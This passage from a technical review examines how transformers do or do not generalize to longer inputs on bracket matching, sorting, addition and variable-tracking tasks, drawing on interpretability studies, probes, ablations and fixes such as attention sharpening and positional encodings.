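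This implies that position alone isn't enough to match brackets. In `([{}])`, the three closers have their openers 1, 3 and 5 places back, the same distances as in reversing a string. A head that matches brackets at any depth therefore needs to use something other than distance, such as a depth marker written by an earlier layer. Han and colleagues' theory doesn't cover addressing by content, and they found a task that extended to longer inputs through content even though the prediction from position was zero. Sarrof and colleagues' theory covers this case by allowing a transformer to test whether two symbols match without knowing in advance which symbols will occur. Under their idealized model of training, a task extends to longer inputs exactly when a certain simplified transformer, whose rules are the same at every position, can perform it.

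Weights that solve a task may exist but be hard to find. In *Exact-Solution Volume and Length Generalization in Transformers*, Zhu and Chiang (2026) calculate the share of possible weights, within fixed bounds, that solves a task perfectly at length n. Their one-layer model receives each token's position and the square of that position. For returning the first symbol, the share stays roughly constant as n grows. For returning the symbol at a requested position, it shrinks in proportion to 1/n³, so making inputs ten times longer reduces the share to a thousandth. It shrinks because a small error in the weights is multiplied by the square of the position, which is 2,500 at position 50 and 250,000 at position 500.

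Zhu and Chiang then normalized the positions to stop this error from growing, and the share shrank only in proportion to 1/n. In models trained on up to 51 symbols and tested at ten times that length, accuracy rose from 60% to 85% (chance is 50%). The improved model had to be retrained, but the change came from calculating where the errors arise rather than from trial and error.

Jerad and colleagues distinguish the usual rotary encoding from a version whose rotations repeat exactly after a whole number of tokens. The usual version can find the token a fixed number of places back, as long as the scores differ by more than the model's rounding errors. When the answer depended on the last symbol, it extended to longer strings than NoPE did at six of seven speed settings. It did worse than NoPE at all seven when the answer depended on the first symbol, or on whether `ab` occurred anywhere in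 the string.

The repeating version also lets a model distinguish odd positions from even ones. Models with suitable repeating rotations generalized to longer strings like `ababab`, while models with the usual version did not at any setting. These strings have the same structure as `()()()`, which uses one type of bracket at depth 1. A model could check them by confirming that every odd position has an opener, without remembering any open bracket. An encoding can therefore make a model generalize to longer inputs on a bracket task by supplying a heuristic that happens to be right at every length.

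For transformers without positional encoding (NoPE), the length of the training strings may matter more than their number. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn, 2026) proves that if two such models with fixed numerical precision agree on every string up to a certain length C, they agree on all longer strings too. If the training strings are shorter than C, there is no guarantee, because two models may give the same answers on all of them and still follow different rules. If the strings are only just long enough, the number of examples the guarantee requires grows by a factor of s^C, where s is the number of different symbols. With two symbols and C=20, that factor is about a million. Slightly longer strings reduce it sharply, and longer training strings had the same advantage in the paper's experiments.

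## What has been found inside models that generalize and models that do not

Researchers can't tell from a transformer's training score which of several possible rules it follows. They can look for the rule directly by examining the parts of a trained model, or by changing its internal signals and seeing how its answers change. Most of the models studied this way are small and do one task, so researchers can say fairly precisely what kind of memory each one has.

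### Turning a transformer into a program

Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, convert trained transformers into short, human-readable programs in a variant of RASP. The transformers have one to four layers and were trained on inputs of up to 50 tokens.

The conversion starts with a literal translation. Every route that information can take through the network gets its own variable, and every attention head or feed-forward network becomes one or more lines that combine variables. The translation is exact if a fixed multiplication can replace layer normalization, which rescales each vector by its own spread. The resulting program is very long, at 16,201,616 lines for a four-layer model that finds the most frequent character in a string.

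Pruning then replaces parts of the program with constants wherever doing so barely changes the answers. Where possible, it also replaces the remaining grids of learned numbers with simple operations, such as attending to the previous position. This reduces the 16 million lines to three. A one-layer model for the same task shrinks from 56 lines to an equivalent three-line program.

Huang and colleagues accept a program if it agrees with the transformer on at least 90% of random inputs of up to 150 tokens. An input counts as a disagreement if the two differ at any scored position. They compare the program's output with the transformer's rather than with the correct answer, so a program for a transformer that fails on long inputs would have to reproduce the transformer's mistakes.

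For each task, the researchers kept the model that did best on inputs of 51 to 150 tokens. The formal languages are sets of strings that follow a fixed rule, and four of them are bracket languages.

| | Extended to longer inputs | Gave a program | Did not extend | Gave a program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic tasks | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Formal languages | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

The split is less clean than it looks in the table. When Huang and colleagues retrained models from other random starting points, at least three that fell short on longer inputs still yielded programs. Some of the models that failed on longer inputs had never learned the task. The binary addition model solved only 50% of problems within its training lengths, so its lack of a program is weak evidence about why models that learn their task fail on longer inputs.

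A failed extraction also does not show that a model has no simple algorithm. For five languages, the model generalized to longer inputs but the method extracted no program. One of these languages has one bracket type and a maximum depth of 3, and its model was perfect at every length tested. The method produced programs for the same language at depths of 2, 4 and 12, so depth 3 alone is unlikely to require a more complicated algorithm. The extraction failed because the method could not replace layer normalization with a fixed multiplication.

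Another of the five is a version of the overwriting task described earlier. Each 0 or 1 overwrites the stored value, each 2 leaves it unchanged, and the string may end when the value is 0. According to a 2025 theory by Xinting Huang and others, no C-RASP program can perform this task, but a one-layer transformer was perfect on strings of up to 150 tokens. Huang and colleagues suggest that their test strings were too easy, which seems right. If the three symbols are equally common, the model has to look back past ten or more 2s only about once in 59,000 times, so its score on long strings mostly measures whether it can look back a few tokens.

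The method might also find no program for a failing model because the model behaves erratically on long inputs. To check, Huang and colleagues took six models that were nearly perfect up to 50 tokens, their training range, and poor at 101 to 150, and looked for programs that had to match them only up to 50. The method now found programs for three of the six, but these no longer described the models on longer inputs, where layer normalization began to affect the answers. It still found none for the other three, even though they almost never made a mistake within the training range. Those three are the study's best candidates for models that work by a tangle of fitted heuristics.

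One of the successful programs, which copies strings with no repeated tokens, contains a symbolic store. The first attention step stores at each position the token that came before it. The second finds the position where the stored token matches the one the model has just written, and copies the token at that position. If the string is `c a b` and the model has just written `c`, the second step finds `a`, where the stored token is `c`, and copies `a`. Both operations are the same for every token and position, and the model correctly copied about 99% of strings of 101 to 150 tokens. Zhou and colleagues had inferred this kind of retrieval from behavior alone.

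### A counter for brackets

The program for brackets of one type with a maximum depth of 4 works quite differently. It comes from a one-layer model and has four lines. The first line attends equally to all tokens so far, which gives the shares of openers, closers and the start token among them. The second passes these shares through the feed-forward network, and the last two convert the result into the set of tokens that may come next. If o, c and s are the three shares, the rules are:

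$$\text{opener allowed: } o-c<4s\qquad \text{closer allowed: } o>c\qquad \text{end allowed: } o=c$$

After `(((` there are four tokens including the start token, so o is 3/4 and s is 1/4. Since 3/4 is less than 4×1/4, the model can open another bracket. After `((((`, o is 4/5 and s is 1/5, so o equals 4×s and the model must close a bracket.

This memory is a counter. The program would not work with two bracket types, because averages don't preserve order and no step fetches an earlier bracket. But with one type and exact arithmetic, its rules are correct at any length, so it isn't a fitted heuristic. The start token also solves the earlier problem that the average at depth 4 is different at every length. There is always exactly one start token, so as the input gets longer, its share falls at the same rate as the average at a fixed depth, which provides a threshold that adjusts to length.

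What the start token can't prevent is that the differences get smaller. At depth 3 an opener is allowed and at depth 4 it isn't, and with n tokens the quantity that separates the two cases changes by only 1/n:

| Brackets read, now at depth 3 | o − c | 4s | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 0.150 | 0.200 | 0.050 |
| 149 | 0.0200 | 0.0267 | 0.0067 |
| 511 | 0.0059 | 0.0078 | 0.0020 |

A feed-forward network has to respond differently on either side of that line, and training on 50 tokens requires it to detect differences of about 0.02. The model scored 100% up to 100 tokens and 98.3% at 101 to 150.

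The shrinking margin helps explain why Altabaa and colleagues, whose tests appeared in October 2026, found no model that generalized to longer strings in the same language. Both groups required models to identify the complete set of permitted next tokens at every position, and both searched through more than a hundred models. But Altabaa and colleagues tested up to 512 brackets, where the margin is less than a third of its size at 150. A counter that starts to make errors at 150 tokens could easily fail at 512. Huang and colleagues also trained their models differently, shifting each training string to a random starting position so that no position in the longer tests was new to the model. Testing their depth-4 model on 512 brackets would show how much of the disagreement is due to length alone.

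Programs for other depths are less tidy. At depth 2, the attention step gives openers and closers unequal weight and later steps compensate, which works perfectly up to 150 tokens. Huang and colleagues note that Wen and colleagues had found similar unbalanced attention and expected it to cause problems on much longer strings. At depth 12, one part of the program makes ending more likely when the start token's share is low, which happens when the string is long. This rule comes from the lengths used in training, but the program also properly checks that the brackets balance.

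### Two ways of sorting

Models with the same architecture and training accuracy can also use different mechanisms. In *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026) trained transformers with two layers, one head per layer and no positional encoding to sort 16 different whole numbers. The model writes the numbers from smallest to largest, so at each step it has to find the next largest number after the one it just wrote. Gatmiry and colleagues varied only the random starting weights and examined the models that sorted perfectly at the training length.

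When the second attention layer was removed from each model, some models still sorted perfectly, while the others got almost every list wrong. When intact, the models that depended on both attention layers could sort much longer lists almost perfectly, but those that used only one could not.

Longer lists are harder because the numbers are packed more closely. When 16 numbers come from a range of 256, about one in 16 neighbouring pairs is consecutive, such as 41 and 42. Half the pairs are consecutive with 128 numbers, and all of them are with 256. At the training length, a model that relies on one attention layer gives substantial attention (a weight above 0.04) to 3.6 numbers on average, and later parts of the network choose the next number from among them. When the list is eight times longer, the average is 8.7.

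These models also fail on 16 consecutive numbers, a list no longer than those they trained on. Such lists almost never occur in random training data, so the models could score 100% without handling them. Length matters only because a kind of input that is rare at the training length becomes common in longer lists. Well-chosen lists of the training length would have exposed the weakness sooner than any longer list.

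In the models that use both layers, the first attention layer finds the right number about 86% of the time and the second about 99.5%. Gatmiry and colleagues propose that the first layer supplies an upper limit and the second searches only between the current number and that limit. They tested this by forcing the first layer's attention onto a number they chose. The second layer's attention usually moved up with the chosen number and stayed below it, but stopped following when that number was far away.

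The starting weights determine which mechanism a model learns. In one set of 100 models, 26 used both layers. Raising the scale of the second layer's starting weights from 0.010 to 0.013 increased the number to 100, and raising the first layer's scale to 0.012 reduced it to zero.

The failing models also fetch numbers by content, with the same weights at every step, so they have a reusable way to fetch a number. But their reads are too coarse to separate neighbouring values, which is closer to an access failure than to a missing operation.

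A model that uses more of its network hasn't necessarily learned a better rule, either. When Gatmiry and colleagues trained models of the same architecture to find the smallest of 16 numbers, those that used only one attention layer generalized better to longer lists than those that used both. The models that used both had trouble when many numbers were close to the minimum, which again becomes common in longer lists. They did better than the simpler models on some lists with repeated numbers, where n copies of the second-smallest value compete for attention with one copy of the smallest. The smallest value gets the larger share only if its score is higher by more than log n, or about 2.8 for 16 copies. Which model does better on longer lists therefore depends on which of these weaknesses the lists expose.

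### Finding the matching bracket

When there are several bracket types, the model has to recover which bracket is open. Sharma and colleagues looked for the step that does this in transformers with two layers and one head per layer. At a closing bracket, the second layer puts about 98% or more of its attention on the matching opening bracket, which would get between 1% and 2% if attention were spread evenly.

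They then blocked that single connection by setting its attention score to minus infinity before the softmax. On four harder languages, with 20 to 40 bracket types and depth limits of 10 to 18, accuracy on distant pairs fell by 0.967 on average, from nearly 1 to nearly 0. Blocking a random connection lowered it by only 0.014.

To locate the step more exactly, they replaced an opening bracket with one of another type, which made the model predict the wrong closing bracket. They then copied in vectors from a run on the original string. Copying the vector at the closing bracket from just after the second layer's attention always restored the right answer, but this was guaranteed because everything later depends on that vector. The informative result is that copying it from any earlier point never did.

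The same models contain a record of depth that seems to make no difference to their answers. Sharma and colleagues used probes, which are simple formulas that a researcher fits to predict some quantity from a model's vectors. The predictions of their depth probe had a correlation of 0.67 with the true depth. Removing the direction that the probe relied on did not lower accuracy on the harder languages at all. They did the same with the distance between brackets in the tree of nesting:

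| Directions removed, out of 64 | Loss of accuracy, directions that carry distance | Loss of accuracy, random directions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.000 | 0.197 |
| 8 | 0.015 | 0.485 |
| 32 | 0.458 | 0.751 |

Probes could recover depth and distance from the model, but removing that information did less damage than removing random directions. A successful probe therefore doesn't show that the model uses its memory.

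These models may still use depth, though. The probes read vectors from the last layer, after the model has retrieved the opener and no longer needs the information that helped find it. When Sharma and colleagues instead removed the probes' directions from the queries and keys, before the model computed its attention scores, attention to the matching opener fell by 0.78 to 0.89. They infer that attention probably uses this depth information. However, they removed 8 to 32 directions, and the table above shows that removing that many at random can do serious damage. They didn't compare their result with random removals from the queries and keys. Still, the result fits the repeated retrieval described earlier, which uses depth as part of the address.

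The study's accuracy of at least 99.4% on strings described as out of distribution does not show that the transformer generalizes to greater depth, because those strings were new only to the probes. Sharma and colleagues fitted a probe to strings of up to 64 tokens, or up to depth 4, and tested it on strings of at least 128 tokens, or at least depth 8. The transformer had trained on strings of up to 512 tokens and depth 10, so the test strings were within its training range.

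The comparison shows that a simplified explanation can fail badly at depths it wasn't fitted to. On the deeper strings, the depth probe's estimates were worse than always guessing the average depth, even though the model still closed brackets correctly. Anyone who trusted the probe would have wrongly concluded that the model had lost track of the nesting depth.

Within its training range, this model comes close to having a symbolic store. A single head retrieves just the matching opener for every bracket type and at every depth in that range, and the model's answer depends on it. Closed brackets stay where they were and attention skips them, so the model keeps no stack. Nobody has shown whether the head would still find the right opener at depth 11.

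Sharma and colleagues repeated the test on simple sentences in which a verb must agree with its subject despite up to three distracting phrases between them. In three of four models, blocking the second layer's attention from the verb to the subject reduced accuracy to chance. The fourth model got some of the information through the first layer, and it failed only when they blocked the connection in both layers. A bracket model trained from another random start likewise did the whole lookup in its first layer. So even if blocking a connection in one layer has little effect, the model may still use the information.

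### Depth as the answer

Removing depth had the opposite effect in Singh (2026), *Causal Evidence of Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers*. Singh trained a one-layer transformer to predict every token that could come next in strings of 2 to 50 tokens. Each bracket type had to balance only with itself, so `([)]` was correct even though it is badly nested. Singh then fitted a probe for the depth of one bracket type and removed the probe's main direction from the model's final vectors. With six bracket types, the share of strings that the model got entirely right fell to almost zero, while removing random directions had no effect.

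The title calls the removed signal a stack representation, but the task requires only one counter for each bracket type. A closer of a given type is allowed whenever at least one bracket of that type is open, so the counts determine every answer. Singh also removed the direction just before the output layer, without rerunning the rest of the transformer. The experiment therefore shows that the output layer uses the counts, but not how the model keeps them or whether earlier layers use them.

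The result also does not conflict with that of Sharma and colleagues, who scored the choice of closing bracket. That choice depends on the type of the matching opening bracket. Once the model has retrieved the type, knowing the depth does not help it choose, whereas in Singh's task the depth is almost the answer itself.

### A stack record in a language model

The best evidence so far for an actual stack comes from a pretrained language model. In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) examined Pythia-1B, a 16-layer model with about a billion parameters, trained on data that included ordinary text and source code. They gave it strings with four types of bracket, nested up to 16 deep. It predicted the right closing bracket only 61.4% of the time, but most of its errors were opening brackets, which would often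 have been legal too. Among the four closing brackets alone, it ranked the right one first in 86% of cases.

They modelled the part of each vector that depends on the stack as a sum with one term for each open bracket:

$$\hat h=b+\sum_{i=1}^{d}\left(o_i+e_{i,\sigma[i]}\right)$$

Here d is the current depth, o_i records that slot i, counting from the bottom, is occupied, and e records the type of bracket in it. This has much the same form as Smolensky's tensor product memory. Six slots with four bracket types take up 24 directions.

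Ji and colleagues removed those directions from the output of eight parts of the network that appear to maintain the record, all in the second to sixth layers. Accuracy on new strings fell from 61.4% to 14.8%. Removing the same number of random directions left it between 58.4% and 62.6%. Pythia-1B therefore keeps information about which brackets are open, in the form that a stack would require, and its predictions depend on that information.

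The record is faint. A probe on the sixth layer correctly read the type in the bottom slot 79% of the time, but the type in the fourth slot only 50% of the time. Guessing among the four types would be right about 25% of the time. Removing a record is also a cruder test than swapping one bracket type for another in the top slot and checking whether the predicted closing bracket changes to match.

Evidence that every slot uses the same code is also weaker than it looks. In strings nested up to 15 deep, the codes for the four types form a similar tetrahedron in every slot, once rotated to line up with the first slot. But any four points at equal distances from one another form a regular tetrahedron, so the similarity may mean only that the types are about equally easy to tell apart in each slot. If the slots shared a code, they would use the same directions for the types, or there would be a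 consistent way to convert one slot's directions into the next's.

Pythia-1B also searches for the matching opener directly, as the small models do. One late attention head puts its highest weight on the right opener in about 18% of cases, averaged over distances of 2 to 24 tokens. This falls only to 15% when the head's scores use just the part of each key and query without rotary encoding, but to 0.04% when they use just the rotary part. When Ji and colleagues replaced the opener's key with one for a different bracket type from the same position in another string, the head's attention to the opener fell by about two thirds. So this head selects tokens mainly by content, and the model seems to combine a running record with a search.

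The study shows that removing heads one at a time can understate their importance, because the remaining heads make up for the missing one. At one stage of training, removing each of the first layer's eight heads separately changed the model's preference for the right closer by less than 0.5 in total. Removing all eight together lowered it by 2.8, out of about 3.6.

### Following variables

Wu and colleagues conducted the most detailed study of pointers, using 17-line programs with chains of up to four steps. By the end of training, their model answered more than 99.9% of new programs correctly.

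The model learned in stages. At first it guessed digits and was right 12% of the time. Accuracy then jumped to 56% as the model learned to answer with the digit on the first or second line. This shortcut worked because the procedure that generated the programs favoured long chains, and the digit at the start of a long chain tends to come early in the program. Much later, accuracy rose to 99%. Six training runs from different starting points all went through the same stages.

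Wu and colleagues traced the final mechanism by running the model on pairs of programs that differed in a single digit and copying vectors from one run into the other. Suppose the program contains b=8, q=b and z=q, and the model has to output the value of z. In the middle layers, the vector at the end of q=b picks up the 8 from the line above, and the vector at the end of z=q then picks it up from there. Copying a vector changes the answer only at the positions and layers the digit has reached, so the researchers could follow it along the chain.

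They also found 10 directions that carry the digit and 26 that carry the variable's name. Swapping only the digit directions between two programs changed the answer as predicted 92.17% of the time, and swapping only the name directions did so 87.08% of the time. These results show that the model stores contents and addresses separately and that its answer depends on both. The evidence for the stack record in Pythia-1B lacks this kind of swap test.

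The model can also combine familiar variables and digits in new pairs. Wu and colleagues trained another copy without 10% of the possible variable-digit pairs, and it handled the missing pairs as well as the rest, which it could not have done with a table of memorized pairs. However, the model doesn't keep a complete list of variables and their values. Probes at the end of each line recovered a given variable's value at most 31% of the time, which suggests that the model retrieves only what a query needs and leaves the rest in place.

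Larger language models seem to use something similar. Wu and colleagues report that Feng and Steinhardt found matching labels on things and their attributes in every sufficiently large model from two families, and could transplant these labels from one task to another. Dai and colleagues found that some of this information records the order in which things appear, and that changing it changes which attribute the model assigns to each thing. If models look things up partly by order, long lists should cause some of the same difficulties as counting positions.

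In the small model, the early shortcut never went away. When the answer is on the first line, the digit still jumps straight to the end of the program in the first layers, as it did before the model learned to follow chains. The newer mechanism overrides the shortcut only when the two disagree. (The habit of answering from the second line did fade.)

Wu and colleagues tested the model on programs of 2 to 25 lines. When the answer was on the second line or later, accuracy stayed high at every length. When it was on the first line, accuracy dropped sharply below 14 lines and above 17. The model has a general way of following variables, but it still fails just outside its training range because a heuristic it learned earlier takes precedence. Testing only programs with the answer on the first line would have wrongly suggested that the model had nothing better than a heuristic.

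Accuracy also stayed high on chains of up to 13 steps, although the training chains had at most four. The exception was when the answer was near the top of the program, where accuracy fell as the chains grew. This is some of the most direct evidence that a transformer can generalize to greater depth using a memory that researchers have examined inside the model.

Correct answers on the longest chains may not show that the model followed them. The first line always assigns a digit, since there is no earlier variable to refer to. If the programs still had 16 assignments, a chain of 13 steps left only three lines outside it. When the answer was not on the first line, that line was one of the three, so at most two others could hold a competing digit. A model that avoided the first line and picked any other digit would often be right without following the chain. The tracing is also weakest on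 long chains, where it would help most. Even in chains of four steps, the copied digit's effect fades after the second step, and in some programs it disappears. Chains of about eight steps, which leave room for more competing digits, would better test whether the same mechanism is still at work.

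## What success after a fix shows

Because looking inside a model takes a lot of work, researchers more often change something about a failing model, try again and find that it now succeeds. Zhou, Alon and colleagues conclude from their best runs on 100-digit addition that nothing inherent in the design of transformers prevents length generalization. They may well be right about the design. But most fixes replace the old model with a new one, so whether a fix changes what we should conclude about the model that failed depends on what the fix altered.

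### Same weights, different reading

We learn the most about the old model from a fix that leaves the weights unchanged and adjusts only the positions or the sharpness of attention at test time.

Mohsenvand (2026), in *Attention at Absolute Zero*, trained networks to pick the item with the highest priority from sets of at most 16. One design compares the items with each other and counts how many outrank each one. During training the comparisons are soft, so a narrow win counts as only part of a win. On sets of 4,096 items, this network was right only 42% of the time. Mohsenvand then made each comparison a plain yes or no, without changing the weights, and accuracy was at least 99.96% at every size in all ten training runs. The network had learned the right comparisons, and its errors came from the soft counting.

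Mohsenvand trained six networks to decide whether two cards on a table complete a set with a card in hand, using tables of 8 cards. With 364 cards, they were right 72.0% of the time. Sharpening their attention by multiplying the scores by 2, 4 and 8 raised this to 83.1%, 98.7% and 99.7%. Multiplying every score by the same number doesn't change their order, so it adds no information about which cards are right. These networks too must already have ranked the right cards highest in nearly every case.

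The same kind of repair can also fail, because sharper attention can't correct scores that are in the wrong order. Another of Mohsenvand's networks used ordinary softmax attention to find the highest-priority item. Even when only the top-scoring item counted, the network was right on only 36.3% of sets of 4,096 items. The items came in several classes, and the network had learned to add a small bonus to the scores of some classes, worth a few thousandths of the priority range. If 16 items are spread evenly over that range, neighbours are about 0.06 apart and the bonus hardly matters. With 4,096 items, neighbours are about 0.0002 apart, so the network often picks an item from the wrong class.

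Unlike standard transformers, the networks that counted and matched cards keep a vector for every pair of items, so gains this large may be unusual elsewhere. But the reasoning about the order of the scores applies to any attention head.

Singh and colleagues found a failure of this kind in an attention head with learned absolute positions. Its accuracy stayed at chance after each of three adjustments at test time. On long strings, the head kept attending to a position inside its training range. When training included a penalty on large weights, that position was usually near where the answer would be in a 16-token string, the longest in training. The head had learned where the answer tends to be but had not learned a rule for finding it elsewhere.

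A failed repair isn't always evidence against the mechanism, though, because some counters rely on nearly even attention. If a head gives each opener 10% more weight than each closer, and later layers compensate, multiplying the scores by 8 makes each opener weigh more than twice as much as a closer. The sharper attention would break a counter that had been working.

One check is whether the repair preserves answers that were already right. Han and colleagues point out that a causal mask prevents tokens in the early part of a longer string from attending to the tokens added after them. With ordinary positions, a model trained on 64 tokens should therefore process the first 64 tokens of a longer string as it would process them alone. Squeezing the positions to fit a longer string removes this guarantee, so it can introduce new errors.

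### A new encoding and new weights

Retraining the same architecture with another encoding shows what that architecture can learn. It gives little direct information about the old weights, even if the old and new models made identical predictions throughout training. Han and colleagues show that even with one encoding, two sets of weights can produce the same attention scores at every position seen in training and different scores at later ones. In that case, we can't tell from perfect training accuracy which set a model has.

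A model trained with a new encoding may also learn a different algorithm. In early experiments, Gatmiry and colleagues found that adding positional encodings to their sorting models produced more complicated mechanisms that were hard to interpret. Each token attended to itself, and the model's accuracy depended on this. Other changes that seem to have little to do with memory also affected how the models sorted. When the numbers came from a range of 64, nearly all the models sorted with one attention layer, but with a range of 512 most used both. With a range of 256, all the models used both layers when their vectors had 32 entries, but none did when the vectors had 80.

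Zhou, Alon and colleagues kept the encoding fixed and varied the longest numbers in training. The models trained on shorter numbers got more examples, from 30 million at 40 digits up to 120 million at 10 digits, but extended less far:

| Longest numbers in training | Longest numbers added successfully |
|---|---|
| 10 digits | 10 digits |
| 20 digits | 25 digits |
| 30 digits | 45 digits |
| 40 digits | 100 digits |

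The model trained on 40 digits shows that this architecture and encoding can support a procedure that works on inputs much longer than those in training. This doesn't establish that the model trained on 10 digits had learned the same procedure and only lacked access to the digits.

Successful retraining can still weaken the original argument from failure, though it adds no direct evidence that the old model had a store. If a new encoding makes the model succeed, the old encoding was probably a serious obstacle, and even a model with a store might well have failed because of it. In the earlier calculation with invented numbers, raising the chance of failure for a model with a store from 10% to 60% lowers the probability that the old model had no store from 0.90 to 0.61.

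### Positions that do part of the task

When positions match the structure of the task, the designer has supplied some of the addressing. Zhou, Alon and colleagues divide addition into finding the two digits that belong together and adding them with any carry. They consider finding the digits the harder part, because each step has only a limited number of possible sums. They label corresponding digits with the same letter, so 42+39=81 becomes `a4b2+a3b9=a8b1` and the model can find the digits to add by matching letters.

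A model that succeeds with these labels has shown that it can match letters and add digits, but not that it can work out which digits belong together without them. The success at 100 digits is therefore good evidence that transformers can apply a learned step many times, and weaker evidence that they can create the addresses the step needs.

Fixes differ in how much of the solution the designer supplies. Random labels that only mark which tokens go together still leave the model to search for a match. Using each bracket's nesting depth as its position supplies more of the solution.

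### An added memory or loop

When a model is given an extra memory or a layer that it applies repeatedly, it may succeed because of the addition, even if the original weights stay frozen. Mohsenvand attached a looped network to a language model with 7 billion parameters. The language model read statements such as "Maria Lopez is the mother of Tom Baker", and the looped network learned to chain them together to decide whether one person was another's ancestor. After training on at most 16 statements, the combined model answered every question correctly with 1,000 statements in all six training runs, while the language model alone fell to 44%.

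The frozen language model must have supplied usable information about each statement, or the added component would have had nothing to chain. But that component did the chaining, so the success isn't evidence that the language model could chain the statements internally.

The details of a fix can matter more than whether it uses a loop. Mohsenvand trained two looped networks to find shortest routes on small maps, where no route was longer than 15 roads. Each network was then tested on a map of 250 towns, the farthest 63 roads from the start, and had to name the town just before each town on the shortest route to it. One network carried continuous numbers from loop to loop, and its three runs got 58, 27 and 137 towns right. The other rebuilt its state in every loop from yes-or-no comparisons and got all 250 right in all three runs. This second network also had a built-in rule for adding up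 road lengths, so its success wasn't due to training alone.

An added memory doesn't guarantee success on longer inputs either. *Parallelizable Neural Turing Machines* (2026) tests two kinds of network that read from and write to an external memory. Both were nearly perfect within their training lengths and slightly beyond, but became unstable on inputs longer than 40. Between lengths 70 and 120, accuracy fell to zero in many runs of the version designed for parallel computing, while the older version usually stayed above zero.

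### One bracket model and four fixes

Suppose a transformer learns to close two types of bracket in strings of up to 64 tokens, nested at most 4 deep. It is nearly perfect on new strings of that kind but fails at 256 tokens, even though the depth is still at most 4. Each of the fixes below restores its accuracy at 256 tokens.

| Fix | What follows for the old model | What follows for the new model |
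|---|---|---|
| Multiply the attention scores, with the same weights | It had the bracket types and a way to rank the right opener first, but its attention was too spread out | It is the same model with sharper attention |
| Retrain with rotary encoding | Its old encoding may have caused the failure, and it may or may not have had a general rule | The architecture can learn a rule that works at 256 tokens |
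| Retrain with each bracket's depth as its position | Very little, except that tracking depth may have been the difficulty | It can find the latest opener with a given number, but may be unable to work out depth |
| Add a stack and retrain | Very little | The combined system can do the task, perhaps by using the stack |

The "perhaps" in the last row is necessary because Delétang and colleagues found that a network can solve a task without using its stack. Removing the stack after training would show whether the new model depends on it.

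Only sharpening the attention gives fairly direct evidence about the old model, and even then, the model could rank the right opener first without a stack. None of the four results is evidence about depth 5.

In practice, fixes often combine several changes. The recipe for 100-digit addition uses a new encoding, random positions, reversed digits and matching labels, and the models train with all of them from the start. Researchers have to remove these changes one at a time to find out which part of the success comes from better access and which from a better rule.

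### Working back from success

With one bracket type, success on longer strings doesn't prove that a model uses a stack, because a counter is enough. Huang and colleagues extracted such a counter from a trained model.

With two or more bracket types, one counter isn't enough, but a set of counters is if depth is limited. Altabaa and colleagues prove that C-RASP, the programming language based on counting, can recognize correctly nested strings with any fixed number of bracket types and any fixed maximum depth. A program can keep a separate count for each type at each depth, adding 1 when a bracket of that type opens at that depth and subtracting 1 when it closes. After `[]([`, the counts at depth 1 are 0 for `[` and 1 for `(`, and the count at depth 2 is 1 for `[`, so the open brackets are `(` and then `[`.

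A model can track two bracket types to a maximum depth of 4 with just eight counts, one for each type at each depth. With exact arithmetic, this method works on strings of any length, but it has no count for depth 5. So a model could close both types of bracket correctly in very long strings without a stack or any operation that it could reuse at a new depth. It could also succeed without a stack by repeated retrieval, searching each time for the latest opener at the current depth.

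So success on length doesn't carry over to depth. The letter task of Urrutia and colleagues tested longer inputs but not longer chains, which would eventually use up the available letters. They also note that their models sometimes learn to take more than one step per layer. They think this could improve generalization to longer chains but make the models less reliable on longer inputs.

Success in one training run is weak evidence about other runs. Only one of Altabaa and colleagues' models handled longer strings of one bracket type at any depth, and it was one of five with the same design. If the runs are independent, one success in five is compatible with a true success rate from about 0.5% to 72% (95% confidence interval). A small experiment can also miss a solution that training finds fairly often. In one group of sorting models, 26 out of 100 used the mechanism that extends to longer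 lists. At that rate, five runs would all miss it about 22% of the time.

A single success refutes the claim that an architecture can never do something, but researchers have to examine a particular model to learn what it does.

### Does a real memory need the right encoding?

A sceptic can reply that a mechanism isn't general if it works only when an engineer has chosen the right encoding. Zhou, Alon and colleagues say that earlier fixes are often "overly ad-hoc", and their recipe also adds labels made for arithmetic. In the tests by Altabaa and colleagues, different tasks needed different encodings. If someone has to pick a new encoding for every task, some of the generality comes from that person.

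Every memory needs working addresses. When He and Wu gave a trained network longer clocks, it reversed far longer strings with the same learned controller. This suggests that the network could already store and retrieve symbols but lacked enough addresses for longer strings. Similarly, a filing cabinet with two-digit drawer labels can't label a hundred-and-first drawer, but adding a third digit allows more drawers without changing how people file or fetch documents.

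The filing comparison assumes that the method of filing stays the same. A retrained transformer has new weights and may have a new method too, so the answer works best for repairs that keep the weights. It works badly for encodings that depend on the solution, such as one that numbers brackets by depth, because using them is more like having an assistant who puts the right document in the top drawer.

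It would be fairer to demand one encoding that works across many tasks and is chosen before anyone knows what they are. The best choice may depend on how many tasks the model learns together. Models without positional encoding often do well when they learn a single task. But when Cai, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained models on related tasks together in *Extrapolation by Association*, one task benefited from another much more with rotary encoding than with no positional encoding.

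### Tests that could tell the mechanisms apart

The most direct test is to restore the model's access to its memory without changing its weights, after deciding what result would count as evidence. If attention has spread too widely, accuracy should rise steadily as attention gets sharper, as it did in the card task. The same repair should also be tried on a model known to lack the mechanism. If that model improves just as much, the repair must be adding something besides access.

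A second test forces attention onto the right item at depths that never occurred in training. Gatmiry and colleagues forced attention in a similar way in models that sort lists of a fixed length. In 23 models that use both attention layers, they made the second layer attend to a chosen number, and the model then wrote that number nearly every time. When they instead changed what the first layer passed directly to the output, that layer's direct influence faded as the gap between neighbouring numbers grew. The experiment therefore identified the second layer's attention as the step that controls the answer.

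A researcher could train a model on brackets nested up to 10 deep, test it on strings nested 15 deep, and force the relevant attention head to attend to the matching opener. If the model then chooses the right closer, it can still read the bracket's type but failed to find the opener without help. If it still chooses wrongly, either it can't use the opener's type at the new depth or it gets the type through other parts of the network. The researcher should also force attention onto a wrong opener, because a model that reads the type of whichever opener the head attends to would then choose the closer for that one.

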